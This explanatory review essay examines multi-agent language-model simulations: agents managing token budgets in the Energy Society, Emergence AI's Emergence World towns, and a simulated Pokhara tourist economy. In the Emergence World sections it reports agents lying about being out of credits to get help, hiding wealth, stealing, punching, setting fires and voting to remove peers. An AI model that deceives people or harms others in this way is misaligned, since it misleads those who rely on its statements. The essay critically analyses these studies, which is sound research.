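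Research on practical tasks also suggests that models are poor at managing such budgets. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents systematically underestimate how many tokens they will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier agents and found that their ability to predict their remaining costs was only weakly correlated with their capability ($r \approx 0.35$). *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that token use on the same task can vary more than tenfold between runs, so an average can also mislead. A single day of unusually high token use could use up Qwen3.5-9B's entire starting balance in the Energy Society.

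### Donations that lowered the total

Agents made no donations when they competed. When they were told to maximize the group's total energy, Gemma4-E4B used 29 percent of its actions to donate, and nearly all donations went to the two larger models.

| Model | Days active, competing | Days active, cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 |
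| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Total (of 150) | 109.2 | 112.2 |

Cooperation mostly moved active days from the smaller models to the larger ones. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the donors may have meant to preserve the group's ability to earn, but the donations worked against the stated goal. Qwen3.5-9B earned an average of only 0.36 units for each unit it spent in these runs, so the group would have had more energy if it had left the larger models inactive.

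Removing the daily recommendations helped much more. Agents chose the same question more often (21 times per run instead of 13 when competing), but they saved the energy that the discussion had used. Total active days rose from 109 to 133 in the competitive version and from 112 to 143 in the cooperative one. In the fishery, talking used up no resources, so its benefits didn't have to make up for a loss.

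The agents showed almost no hostility. When they could give up 10 units to spoil a question for everyone, only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in all. In the competitive version, all three smaller models stayed active throughout even with half as many questions.

### A drained pool or an overspent account?

When agents drain a shared pool, each agent's use may look reasonable on its own, but all of them bear the damage, as on Hardin's pasture. In the scarce reserve, 2.75 kWh a night was no more than an agent needed, but four such requests exceeded what the source could replace. When an agent overspends its own account, it bears the whole loss, and its neighbours can keep working unless they choose to rescue it.

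The Energy Society's questions are also a shared resource in a limited sense, since two agents can split a reward. But the agents can't use them up, because new questions arrive every day regardless of how many the agents attempted the day before.

Both failures can occur when agents pay for their own computation and refill their accounts from a common pool. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an organization that gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for calls to a model. If the credits run out by noon, the total used doesn't show whether the cause was too many agents with moderate needs or one agent that reasoned at great length.

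A record of each agent's requests, receipts and spending would help. Suppose an agent starts with $b_0$ units, requests $q_t$ on day $t$, receives $d_t$ (which may be less) and spends $c_t$. It stops when

$$b_0 + \sum_t (d_t - c_t) \le 0.$$

One can then repeat the sum with $q_t$ in place of $d_t$, as if the pool had met every request. If the balance stays positive, the empty pool is the immediate cause. If it still reaches zero, the agent was using more energy than it requested. This calculation works only if agents don't repeat an unmet request the next day, because the sum would count the same need twice.

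The pattern across agents also helps identify the cause. When a pool serves everyone the same fraction, its users run short on the same day, and the agents with the smallest savings stop first. If one agent fails while the pool is still well stocked and others with similar incomes carry on, as happened with Qwen3.5-9B, its own spending is the likelier cause.

But one failure can lead to the other. An agent that overspends will request more from the pool and may empty it for agents that were careful, so a researcher who used only the request test would blame the pool for their failure. To find the source, the researcher could run each agent alone with its fair share of the pool. An agent that still fails has a spending problem. If all the agents survive alone but fail together, the group has a problem with sharing. Explaining deaths from energy loss in a simulated town such as Emergence World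 would require the same comparison.

Even this test would not show whether an agent that fails alone wrote too much or did badly at earning energy. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) separates the costs of output and wrong answers. All 20 of its agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one condition they pay one unit of currency per token of output and nothing for wrong answers, and in another they pay 500 units for each wrong answer and nothing for tokens. A similar pair of conditions in the Energy Society would show how much of the larger models' losses came from long outputs and how much from failed questions.

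## Emergence World: ten agents in a simulated town

The agents in Emergence World need energy to stay alive, as in the Energy Society, and can pass laws, as in Rehm's version of the lake. They live in a town where they can befriend, rob or punch one another. Emergence AI, a New York company that sells AI agent systems, ran five such towns in spring 2026, each with ten agents. The town with the most crime lost no agents. Two others lost all of theirs, one of them in about four days. Several news reports nevertheless connected these early deaths with the violence in that town.

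Emergence AI published its first results in May 2026 in a website post titled *Emergence World*. A paper with the same title (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account and includes the agents' instructions. All six authors work for the company.

### How an agent stays alive

The town has more than 40 places, including homes, a library and a town hall, and its clock and weather follow New York's. Agents can read real news and search the internet. They act only through tools, which are commands the program carries out, such as walking to a place or writing a blog post. There are more than 120 tools, but many work only in certain places. Each agent has three kinds of memory: an automatic record of events, a diary it writes itself, and notes on its relationships with the others.

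Agents have four needs, which the program measures from 0 to 100: energy, knowledge, self-care and influence. Energy falls constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Running short of the other three isn't fatal. To recharge, an agent has to go home and pay with ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with 3 credits and can earn more at regular competitions, where agents present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. A presentation counts only if it includes evidence, such as a blog post or a record of code that the agent ran. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them.

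Akkil and colleagues do not say how much a recharge costs or how fast energy falls. In the pleas for help that they quote, agents ask for a single credit, so a recharge probably costs about that much.

Any agent can propose a law at the town hall. A law passes when 70 percent of the agents support it. The program counts the law's author as a supporter, so in a town of ten the law needs six more votes. A separate language model, the town's administrator, carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, add a tool, create a new agent or remove an existing one.

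Three of the tools are for crimes. An agent can punch a neighbour, steal everything the neighbour owns (up to 10 credits) or set a building on fire, which closes it for four hours. The tool descriptions label these acts illegal or criminal, but the program still carries them out. Akkil and colleagues included the tools to confront the agents with moral dilemmas.

The instructions also encourage some of these crimes. The list of ways to gain influence includes punching and intimidating others, followed by a note that physical violence is criminal, so an agent that punches a neighbour may be following one instruction while breaking another. The role description for Anchor, a "conflict mediator", recommends physical confrontations, and Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to take what it can. According to the paper, the rules also forbid deception and hoarding, and agents can read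 the prohibitions in the constitution, among other places. But the five founding articles, which the paper prints in full, forbid none of these acts, though they do make stagnation a breach of the social contract.

### Five towns

All five towns had the same ten characters, the same map and the same starting credits. In four of them, one model ran every agent. In the mixed town, Claude and GPT-5-mini each ran two agents, while Gemini and Grok each ran three. The runs were meant to last 15 days.

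| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Blog and billboard posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 281 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about 4 days) | 183 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | 15 | 360 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of those votes were in favour. Emergence AI takes this to mean that the agents approved almost anything. The voting rule may partly explain the high approval rate. A proposal passed automatically once it had six votes, and the average proposal received 5.7, so voting often seems to have ended before every agent had voted.

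Only punches, thefts and fires count as crimes, so the Claude town's record of zero doesn't mean that its agents were honest. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims of poverty against the record of credits and found 18 messages in which a Claude agent asked for help and falsely claimed to have no credits left, more than in any other town. They count a lie told to five neighbours as five messages, so there were fewer than 18 separate episodes.

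The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes and did little else. Some made proposals, but nobody voted on them. At least three agents visited the same building in only 23.5 percent of cases, compared with 88.2 percent in the Claude town. The town lost all ten agents, which is a collapse under the paper's definitions. The paper instead classifies it as "dysfunction without governance", a label those definitions reserve for towns whose population is intact.

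The crime counts are inexact. For the mixed town, Emergence AI gives 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. A language model that checked every logged action for signs of a violation flagged 600. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. The paper counts successful punches, thefts and fires, while Emergence AI's *Emergence World* page for the project's public files lists arson, theft and intimidation.

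Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mixed population may avoid both the best and the worst outcomes. But this town would have had an intermediate outcome even if mixing had no effect. If each agent had fared as its model did in a town of its own, the two Claude and three Gemini agents would have survived and the other five would have died. Only three agents survived, two fewer than that, so the result is no evidence that mixing models protected any of them.

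### What killed the agents

According to Akkil and colleagues, agents die only when their energy runs out or when the town votes to remove them, so no agent can directly beat another to death. The list of tools describes the effect of a punch only as "damages target". If that damage included a loss of energy, violence could have hastened a death.

Violence is unlikely to be the main cause of the deaths. The Gemini town averaged about 46 crimes a day for 15 days, and no agents died. The Grok town averaged about the same number before it died out. The Grok town was more violent at first: the language model that reviewed the logs flagged 315 actions there by the fourth date, compared with 131 in the Gemini town. But the Gemini town later reached similar levels, with 124 flagged actions on its last day. The GPT-5-mini agents all died in a town with almost no crime.

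The Grok agents must therefore have run short of energy in some other way, unless they voted each other out, which seems unlikely because they passed few laws of any kind. They may have lost credits to theft, earned too few, or failed to spend the credits they had.

Theft began on the first evening, when Flora robbed Anchor 73 minutes after the first punch. Anchor had started with only 3 credits, so a single theft could have taken everything it owned. Theft, however, moves credits between agents without destroying any. If it had been the main cause of the deaths, the successful thieves should have lived longer, at least for a while, but all ten agents died within days.

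Low income is a more plausible cause. The ten agents started with 30 credits between them, and once they had spent those, only grants could bring in new ones. The Grok agents published 18 posts, almost none of them long, so they had little written work to present at a competition. But they could have used other evidence, such as a record of code, and the paper doesn't report how many grants they won.

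The best evidence about an individual agent points to the third explanation. In the Grok town, Mira announced that its energy was at 0 percent, that it was dying and that it needed one credit. It held about 15 credits at the time, which was half of what the whole town had started with and probably enough for about 15 recharges. It never recharged. Akkil and colleagues classify this as deception because Mira hid its wealth. But if its energy really was that low, Mira also failed to recharge when nothing else could have saved it. Poverty can't explain its death unless it lost those credits afterward.

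Neither fires nor lost turns can explain a failure to recharge in the Grok town. Agents can recharge only at home, and a fire there could have prevented it, but Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc*, a Romanian news report, lists only six fires in the town, along with more than 100 assaults and dozens of attempted thefts. Six fires of four hours each could not have kept ten agents out of their homes for days. Violations made up at most 4.6 percent of the agents' actions, and the published figures imply that each agent took roughly 400 actions or more, of which it needed only a few to go home and recharge.

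Akkil and colleagues ran the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, which may have affected the result. The instructions are long, and they urge agents to explore, publish, vote and conduct research as well as to watch their energy. A model that doesn't plan before acting could easily overlook the trip home. Repeating the run with reasoning switched on would test this.

Emergence AI reports only that the agents in the GPT-5-mini town did not take the actions they needed to survive. The town had two crimes in a week, too few for theft to be the general cause of the deaths. Some of these agents outlived the Grok agents, which is consistent with the group spending its starting credits on recharging and never earning more, but the published results don't show whether that happened.

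Each agent's credits at death and the time of its last recharge would help to separate these causes. An agent that died with credits had failed to use them, while one that died with none had lost them to thieves, given them away or earned too few. The record of transfers would show which of these three had happened. Akkil and colleagues write that they are releasing the logs, though in June 2026 Emergence AI still listed the record of tool calls as "coming soon".

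In the mixed town, at least one of the seven deaths followed a vote. According to Emergence AI, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after the town's government and Mira's relationship with Flora had broken down. Stansberry Research's *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death*, an investor newsletter and so a weak source, reports that several agents were already dead when Flora burned down the town hall and library on day five, and that Mira had celebrated their deaths as a "successful purge". This doesn't show that Mira or Flora killed them. The causes of the other six deaths remain unclear.

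### Corrections to the press accounts

Press reports often mention the Grok town's crimes and its extinction together. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, gives 180 crimes and extinction in four days. Both facts are roughly right, but a reader could easily think one caused the other. Tyl (2026), in *Five Worlds, Five Fates*, writes that one town burned down in four days, but the town had six temporary fires, which did not destroy it. The headline of a Romanian article, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, describes the models as slaughtering each other, which the rules make impossible.

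The same Romanian article places the couple and the voluntary removal in the Gemini town. This is a mistake, because all ten agents there were alive at the end. Mira and Flora both ran on Gemini but lived in the mixed town.

Of the three crimes, only theft brings in credits, which agents need to pay for energy. In the paper's breakdown for the mixed town, 24 of 237 violations were thefts. The other 90 percent could raise an agent's influence or hurt a rival, but could not earn it credits. The Live Science headline *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* makes crime sound like a way to stay alive, which is misleading for most of these violations.

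The four-day figure is approximate. The paper's daily counts include flagged actions in the Grok town on six dates, from 29 March to 3 April. The first punch came on the evening of 29 March, a few hours into the run, so at least one agent was still active more than four days later.

### Does a model behave worse in bad company?

Akkil and colleagues use the mixed town to argue their most ambitious claim, that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. They call the resulting change "normative drift". If they are right, a company can't establish that a model is safe by testing it alone. The table shows the share of each model's actions that were violations.

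| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Violations there | Rate there | Rate in its own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.04% | 0.0% |

Only one of the two Claude agents placed with other models, Kade, took up intimidation and theft. Emergence AI attributes this behavior to Claude agents generally, and contrasts it with their peacefulness among themselves. On day ten, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

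This episode shows that a Claude agent can retaliate, but it is weak evidence that Kade had learned new norms from its neighbours. Nobody burned down a home in the Claude town, so the comparison can't show whether Kade was influenced by its neighbours or responding to provocation. A better test would be to set fire to one agent's home in an otherwise peaceful Claude town. If that agent also retaliated, provocation alone could explain Kade's behaviour.

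The drop among the Grok agents is larger, from 4.6 to 0.4 percent. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraint of a "low-violation majority" around them, but they also praise the Claude pair for keeping up its research among a "high-violation majority" in the same town. Flora and Mira together committed 91 percent of the violations, so "low-violation majority" fits better.

But the two towns also differ in which characters Grok played. In the Grok town, the early chain of violence involved Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed town, Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, and Grok ran only Blackbox and two less combative characters, a scientist and an engineer. Blackbox committed nine of the ten violations by Grok agents there. The characters can't explain everything, since Anchor committed only three violations in the mixed town despite its instructions to seek confrontation. To separate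 the effect of the model from that of the character, the researchers would have to run several mixed towns and assign the models to different characters each time.

The Grok agents in the mixed town averaged about 760 actions each, compared with more than 4,000 for the Claude agents. They may have died early or acted less often. If they died early, their low violation rate covers only the beginning of the run, before most of the town's violations occurred.

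The crime rates for the single-model towns and the mixed town may not be comparable. The single-model rates seem to come from the reviewing model's broader count, and the mixed-town rates from calls to specific tools. If the GPT-5-mini town's rate of 0.4 percent were based on its two crimes, its ten agents would have taken only 500 actions in total, while two GPT-5-mini agents took about 1,000 in the mixed town. If the rate were based on the 23 actions that the reviewing model flagged, the total would be about 5,750, which is more plausible.

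The total of 70,489 actions across all five towns supports this reading. Under it, each agent in the Claude town would have averaged about 2,000 actions, close to the 1,826 that the paper reports for Kade there. If the rates for the single-model towns were based on Emergence AI's crime counts instead, each Claude agent would have to average about 3,600 actions.

If this reading is correct, the Gemini agents in their own town took about 19,200 actions, of which 683, or 3.6 percent, were crimes. Their rate in the mixed town was 4.2 percent, so they would have behaved slightly worse there, not better as reported. The Grok agents' crime rate would still be lower in the mixed town, but it would fall fivefold, from about 2 percent to 0.4 percent, instead of tenfold.

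The deaths of two agents, Flora and Mira, explain the plateau in the mixed town's crime count more simply than drift does. The two were responsible for nine tenths of the town's violations. Emergence AI connects the plateau with the deaths of seven agents, and Stansberry Research includes Flora and Mira among them. The paper mentions growing restraint as a possible cause and treats the shape of the curve as key evidence that agents influence each other's norms, but losing these two would make the town more peaceful even if the other agents didn't change.

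### Unequal models and an interested company

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in a larger class than the other three models, which may partly explain why its town was the most successful. Akkil and colleagues describe the four models as matched by cost and say they chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions to keep a long experiment affordable, but Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range. Size can't be the only factor, since the Gemini agents ran on a small model and all survived.

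The company ran each configuration several times and reports one representative run. It says the general outcome was the same every time but does not give the number of runs or their survival figures, which limits what anyone can conclude from the differences between models. The paper therefore presents its results as illustrations and makes no statistical claims about which model is best.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its collection of press reports, *Emergence coverage*, includes reports on the launch of several agent products, along with 47 pieces about the first series of towns and 42 about the second. In its post on the first series, the company concludes that future AI systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning safeguards whose correctness can be proved mathematically. By autumn 2026, it was promoting its own work on formal reasoning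 and verified code. This commercial interest is a good reason to want other researchers to repeat the experiment and examine the complete logs, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

The towns provide some support for the recommendation, though it is rather trivial. Agents could commit arson because the program included a tool for it, and removing the tool would have prevented every fire. But blocking harmful actions would not have kept the GPT-5-mini agents alive, because their town had almost no crime and they died from failing to take necessary actions.

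### The second series

Emergence AI soon began a second series with newer models. It was under way in July 2026, according to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview with the company's co-founder. The company released the results on 15 September. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists eight towns. Four ran on American models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), two on Chinese models (DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max) and one on the European model Mistral Medium 3.5, while the eighth was mixed. Each town again had ten agents. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven towns, probably leaving out the mixed one.

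Inc. Russia reports that most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The Grok town again ended on day four. All ten agents had run out of energy, and the program shut them down permanently after 24 hours at zero. The town ended before the disturbances the researchers had planned for all the towns, so the disturbances can't have caused its failure.

The Bulgarian article *Нова притеснителна симулация* attributes the loss of energy to the agents' failure to cooperate. That is possible, since agents can give each other credits and decide together who receives a grant, but it doesn't explain why no agent kept itself alive. If all ten ran out at about the same time, theft is an unlikely cause, because robbed agents would normally run out before the thieves. However, agents that start with equal energy and never recharge would reach zero at about the same time.

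This would also explain why two different Grok models failed after almost the same time. If neither group recharged much, the rate at which the program drains energy would have determined when the agents in both towns died. Only the failure to recharge would then depend on the model. The first Grok town ran without reasoning, so if Grok 4.3 ran with it, a lack of reasoning can't explain both failures.

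The other results fit the idea that the weakness of small models contributed to the earlier deaths. GPT-5-mini's agents had all died within a week, but the town run by GPT-5.5, a newer and larger OpenAI model, lasted the full 16 days. All the towns except Grok's ran for more than two weeks, compared with three of five in the first series. A town may lose residents and keep running, so the length of a run doesn't show how many agents survived. In one scenario Barkley describes, agents voted to "kill" another agent.

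## A town of 100 agents where money stops moving

In the first Grok town, Mira ran out of energy while holding about 15 credits. In other environments, an agent can leave its money unspent without running out of energy, and the simulation reaches its planned end with much of the money idle. In September 2026, researchers described such a case in a model of Lakeside, the tourist quarter of Pokhara in Nepal. The model has 100 agents and 762 businesses on the district's real map.

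The agents work for wages, run businesses, set prices and buy things. The program advances one simulated hour at a time, and agents act by calling tools, for example to change a price or to invite a neighbour to talk. The program checks during the run that every rupee is accounted for, and the researchers recalculated each agent's wealth afterward from its own list of payments. Without these checks, a bug that loses payments could look like an economy in which nobody spends.

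The researchers accepted 91 runs and set seven others aside. Of the accepted runs, 86 lasted two simulated weeks, four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26. The agents used Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in 73 runs and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in the other 18.

### Where the tourists' money went

One experiment varied the number of tourists arriving per hour from 0.5 to 6, with eight or nine seeds at each rate. The table compares the quietest and busiest towns after two weeks. Amounts are in Nepalese rupees, and the row for other customers is business revenue minus tourist spending.

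| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales (of 762) | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per business with sales | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Spending by tourists | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.94 |
| Spending by other customers | 201,731 | 203,374 | 1.01 |
| Wages paid to agents | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
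| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Total revenue is the number of businesses with sales multiplied by the average revenue of each, so the two ratios multiply to give the overall increase:

$$1.50 \times 3.07 \approx 4.6.$$

One and a half times as many businesses made at least one sale, and those that did took in about three times as much. Even in the busiest town, 304 businesses sold nothing in two weeks.

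Revenue rose less than twelvefold because tourists were not the only customers. Others, presumably the agents themselves, accounted for about 70 percent of sales in the quiet town and bought no more in the busy one. The extra revenue of 1,047,637 rupees almost equals the extra spending by tourists. In a real resort, some of this money would circulate again. A waiter who worked more hours during a busy fortnight might eat out more often, and the restaurant would use some of that money to pay its own staff. In the simulated town, businesses paid out only 7,070 rupees of the extra revenue as wages, or less than 1 percent, and even that rise could be chance ($p = 0.42$). As a share of revenue, wages fell from 90 percent to 20 percent.

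The rest apparently stayed in the businesses' accounts. Divided equally, it would have given each agent more than 10,000 rupees, but the median agent's wealth was only 705 rupees higher in the busy town (24,659 instead of 23,954), and this difference was also not significant. The Gini coefficient stayed at 0.67, so the money did not enrich a few owners either.

Prices hardly moved. The town's menus list 3,981 items, and the published percentages amount to 11 repriced items in the quiet town and 13 in the busy one. Real prices are sticky too, which makes this less surprising. Nakamura and Steinsson, in *Five Facts about Prices*, found that 9 to 12 percent of American consumer prices change in a typical month, excluding temporary sales. At that pace, businesses would change roughly 170 to 230 of the town's prices in two weeks. Their data end in 2005, but Cotton and Garga (2026), in *The Price-change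 Statistics We've Weighted For*, find that American prices overall were about as sticky in 2024 as in 1978. They also find that prices for services other than travel change relatively rarely. If restaurant prices do too, the fair comparison is lower, though probably still well above a dozen items.

The researchers use "demand shock" for a difference in tourist numbers between separate runs, rather than a change within one run. An owner in the busy town had never seen the quiet town, and so may have had no reason to think the menu was too cheap. A run in which arrivals jumped from 0.5 to 6 an hour in the second week would better test whether owners respond to change.

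### A gift of 5,000 rupees

Money might also fail to circulate because the agents don't spend what they receive. To test this, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents after the first day and compared them with the other 80, using nine seeds. The gift was nearly twice what an average agent earned in wages over the whole two weeks. When the runs ended 13 days later, the recipients had spent about 165 rupees each and still held 96.7 percent of the gift.

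A household's *marginal propensity to consume* is the share of an additional rupee that it spends. The researchers measured it in two ways, from the money recipients still held and from their extra purchases. They got 3 to 4 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero.

A low propensity matters because one person's spending is another's income. If people spend a share $c$ of any new income, and the sellers pass all of it on to others who do the same, each rupee given away leads to purchases of

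$$c + c^2 + c^3 + \dots = \frac{c}{1 - c}.$$

A total gift of 100,000 rupees produces about 92,000 rupees of purchases when $c = 0.48$, but only about 3,600 when $c = 0.035$. Even the lower figure is too high for the Lakeside town, because businesses there kept nearly all of their additional revenue.

The researchers conclude that agents earn money and hold on to it without spending, but this is true only of marginal income. The agents kept making routine purchases but didn't buy more when they had more money. In the quiet town, they earned about 2,600 rupees each in wages and spent about 2,000, or three quarters, assuming they made all the purchases that tourists didn't. Each agent tried to buy something almost once a day, and about 87 percent of these attempts succeeded.

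### Are people so different?

The researchers cite two studies of people for comparison. *Household Expenditure and the Income Tax Rebates of 2001* (Souleles, Parker and Johnson, 2006) found that American households spent 20 to 40 percent of a tax rebate on nondurable goods in the three months when it arrived, and about two thirds of it over six months. *Fiscal Policy and MPC Heterogeneity* (Jappelli and Pistaferri, 2014) put the average share of extra income that Italian households spend at 48 percent.

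Neither figure closely matches an experiment that ended after 13 days. The American figures cover three to six months, and the Italian one is based on a hypothetical question. Jappelli and Pistaferri's *Fiscal policy and consumption* explains that the survey asked respondents to imagine an unexpected reimbursement worth a month of household income and to say how much they would spend. That reimbursement is at least similar in size to the agents' gift, which was worth almost four weeks of average wages.

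Bank records from the 2020 stimulus payments in the United States allow a comparison over a more similar length of time. Baker, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2021), in *Income, Liquidity, and the Consumption Response to the 2020 Economic Stimulus Payments*, studied mostly lower- and middle-income users of a savings service, who spent about 14 cents of each dollar in the first week and 25 to 30 cents within three months. *High-Frequency Spending Responses to Government Transfer Payments*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports 15 cents in the first week and a much higher 66 cents after 16 weeks. People in both samples spent several times as much in one week as the agents did in almost two.

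Accounting for wealth narrows the gap further. Baker and colleagues found that people with less than $100 in their accounts spent over half of the payment within three months, while those with more than $1,000 spent only about 15 percent. The median agent in the Lakeside town had about 24,000 rupees, or roughly 18 weeks of average wages. If most of that was cash, the better-off Americans are the right comparison. About half of the whole sample's spending came in the first week. If that also held for the better-off, they spent only 7 or 8 percent of the payment that week. The agents' 3 to 4 percent is still lower, but the difference is much smaller than between 3 and 48 percent.

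People also used the money for things a menu doesn't offer. Some of the largest increases Baker and colleagues observed were in payments such as rent, mortgages and student loans. An agent that already buys something nearly every day would need a reason to buy more.

Other evidence that language models spend too little is indirect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S2-MAS*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on records of household finances and had it predict the annual consumption of 1,060 real households. Its predictions were slightly more accurate than a calculation that assumes fully rational households, but its average forecast was 19.7 percent below what the households spent. Unlike the two models in the Lakeside town, this one had learned from human answers, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

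### An order of wealth that only looks frozen

If extra money barely moves, rich agents should stay rich and poor agents poor. The researchers measured this by ranking the agents by wealth at the start and end of each run and calculating the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that no agent changed places, and a value of 0 means that the final order has nothing to do with the first. With 100 agents and no ties, the correlation is

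$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d_i^2}{166{,}650},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places agent $i$ moved. The formula also works backwards, and the fourth column of the table uses it to show how far a typical agent moved (the square root of the average of $d_i^2$).

| Length of run | Runs | Correlation $\rho$ | Typical move | Moved to another fifth | Gini coefficient | Share of richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
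| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 8 places | 21% | 0.672 | 57.7% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 17 places | 45% | 0.654 | 54.1% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 20 places | 46% | 0.643 | 51.2% |

In the longer runs, almost half of the agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking after 12 weeks, and the richest tenth owned a somewhat smaller share. If the final order were random, 80 percent of agents would change fifths, and agents would typically move 41 places. Many studies of agent societies stop after two weeks, and a researcher who stopped then could easily conclude that the distribution of wealth was fixed.

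The figure for 26 weeks comes from a single run, so it can't show what usually happens after half a year. The difference between 2 and 12 weeks is better supported. All four 12-week runs had lower correlations than all nine 2-week runs. If run length made no difference, the probability of that would be 1 in 715.

The two-week figure is also less remarkable than "frozen" makes it sound, since few people would expect neighbours to overtake one another in wealth that quickly. If every two weeks reshuffled the wealth ranking as much as the first two did, the correlation would be about $0.964^6 \approx 0.80$ after 12 weeks and $0.964^{13} \approx 0.62$ after 26. The observed values are higher, so the reshuffling seems to slow down. In the longest simulation, inequality rose quickly at first, then declined and levelled off around week 16.

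### Changing the model, removing the memory

The researchers changed one component at a time and reran the town with the same seeds to find out what drives the agents' behaviour. They replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b (nine seeds), removed the tools for writing, searching and reflecting on memories (six seeds), and, as a control, used a second layout of the same town (six seeds). The table gives the resulting percentage changes.

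| | Second layout | No memory | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wealth | -0.2 | -4.1 | -22.9 |
| Gini coefficient | +0.1 | +0.4 | +5.8 |
| Correlation of wealth ranks | +0.2 | -0.1 | -4.3 |
| Agents changing fifths | -7.5 | -9.0 | +62.4 |
| Tool calls per run | +9.0 | -5.3 | +25.8 |
| Failed economic actions | -15.5 | -4.4 | +110.4 |

Swapping the model changed every outcome, and each change went in the same direction for all nine seeds. Each has $p = 0.0039$, the lowest value the researchers' test can produce with nine pairs of runs. The median agent ended up with almost a quarter less wealth, and economic actions such as purchases failed about twice as often.

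Removing memory had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality. With only six pairs, the test reaches significance only if all six move the same way ($p = 0.031$), so it could easily miss a moderate effect. The 4.1 percent drop in median wealth may be real or may be noise. The researchers also warn that they have not shown memory to be irrelevant. Removing it was unlikely to change much because the agents rarely used it. They called the memory tools 1,369 times per run, about once a day each.

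The second layout, used as a control, didn't change wealth or inequality, as intended, but it raised the number of tool calls and lowered the rate of failed economic actions in all six pairs. Swapping the model changed the rate of failed actions about seven times as much, so this doesn't undermine the main comparison, but it does make small differences less reliable.

The results of the model swap don't cover wages, repricing or the share of a gift that agents spend, the three outcomes that matter most for the flow of money. The researchers nevertheless write that the choice of model governs all of their findings. Elsewhere they write that the design of a town like this concentrates windfalls in its businesses, however capable the model is. The evidence better supports the second explanation for the missing wage increases.

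### Too many conversations

The tools for holding conversations failed almost every time. Invitations to talk failed 97.2 percent of the time with Qwen and 94.8 percent with gpt-oss-20b, although this was the second most used tool, after the one for looking around. All 1,413 attempts to accept an invitation failed, as did 97.7 percent of attempts to leave a conversation. These three tools account for four fifths of all failures. The other tools failed 4 percent of the time.

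The usual reason for the failures was a limit on how many conversations an agent could be in at once. In one run that the researchers examined, the program returned the error for this limit 3,894 times. They chose the limit themselves and say the failures are not evidence about the models' social abilities. Agents seem to have been trapped, because an agent at the limit has to leave a conversation before it can join another, and agents almost never managed to leave one.

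The agents' reaction is evidence about the models, because they received a plain message explaining the problem, thousands of times, and went on calling the same tool about as often as before. As with the unchanged menus, the agents continued a routine despite information that could have led them to change it. The blocked conversations may also have contributed to the flat wages, since an agent that can't talk to its employer can't ask for a raise.

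### Stagnation, and the missing test

The town did not collapse. All 91 accepted runs reached their planned length, businesses kept selling, and agents kept working and shopping. The buildup of idle money was also reversible, unlike the emptying of a lake, because an owner could have raised wages at any hour and the money would have started to reach the agents.

This kind of stagnation can occur only where the agents set wages and prices. In EconAgent, the program raises both whenever demand exceeds supply, even if the agents don't notice the extra demand. In SimCity, language models do run the firms, but Feng and colleagues report that its economy matches a list of known macroeconomic patterns, so letting language models run firms doesn't always cause stagnation.

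The Lakeside results don't show how much of the standstill comes from the models. The researchers deliberately made menus sticky, but agents also used the price tool only about 18 times per run, and the study doesn't separate the two causes. Both models are small for 2026, and a third, Mistral Small 3.2, couldn't complete one simulated hour on the researchers' system. The town has one map and no government that could tax the businesses' idle money and spend it.

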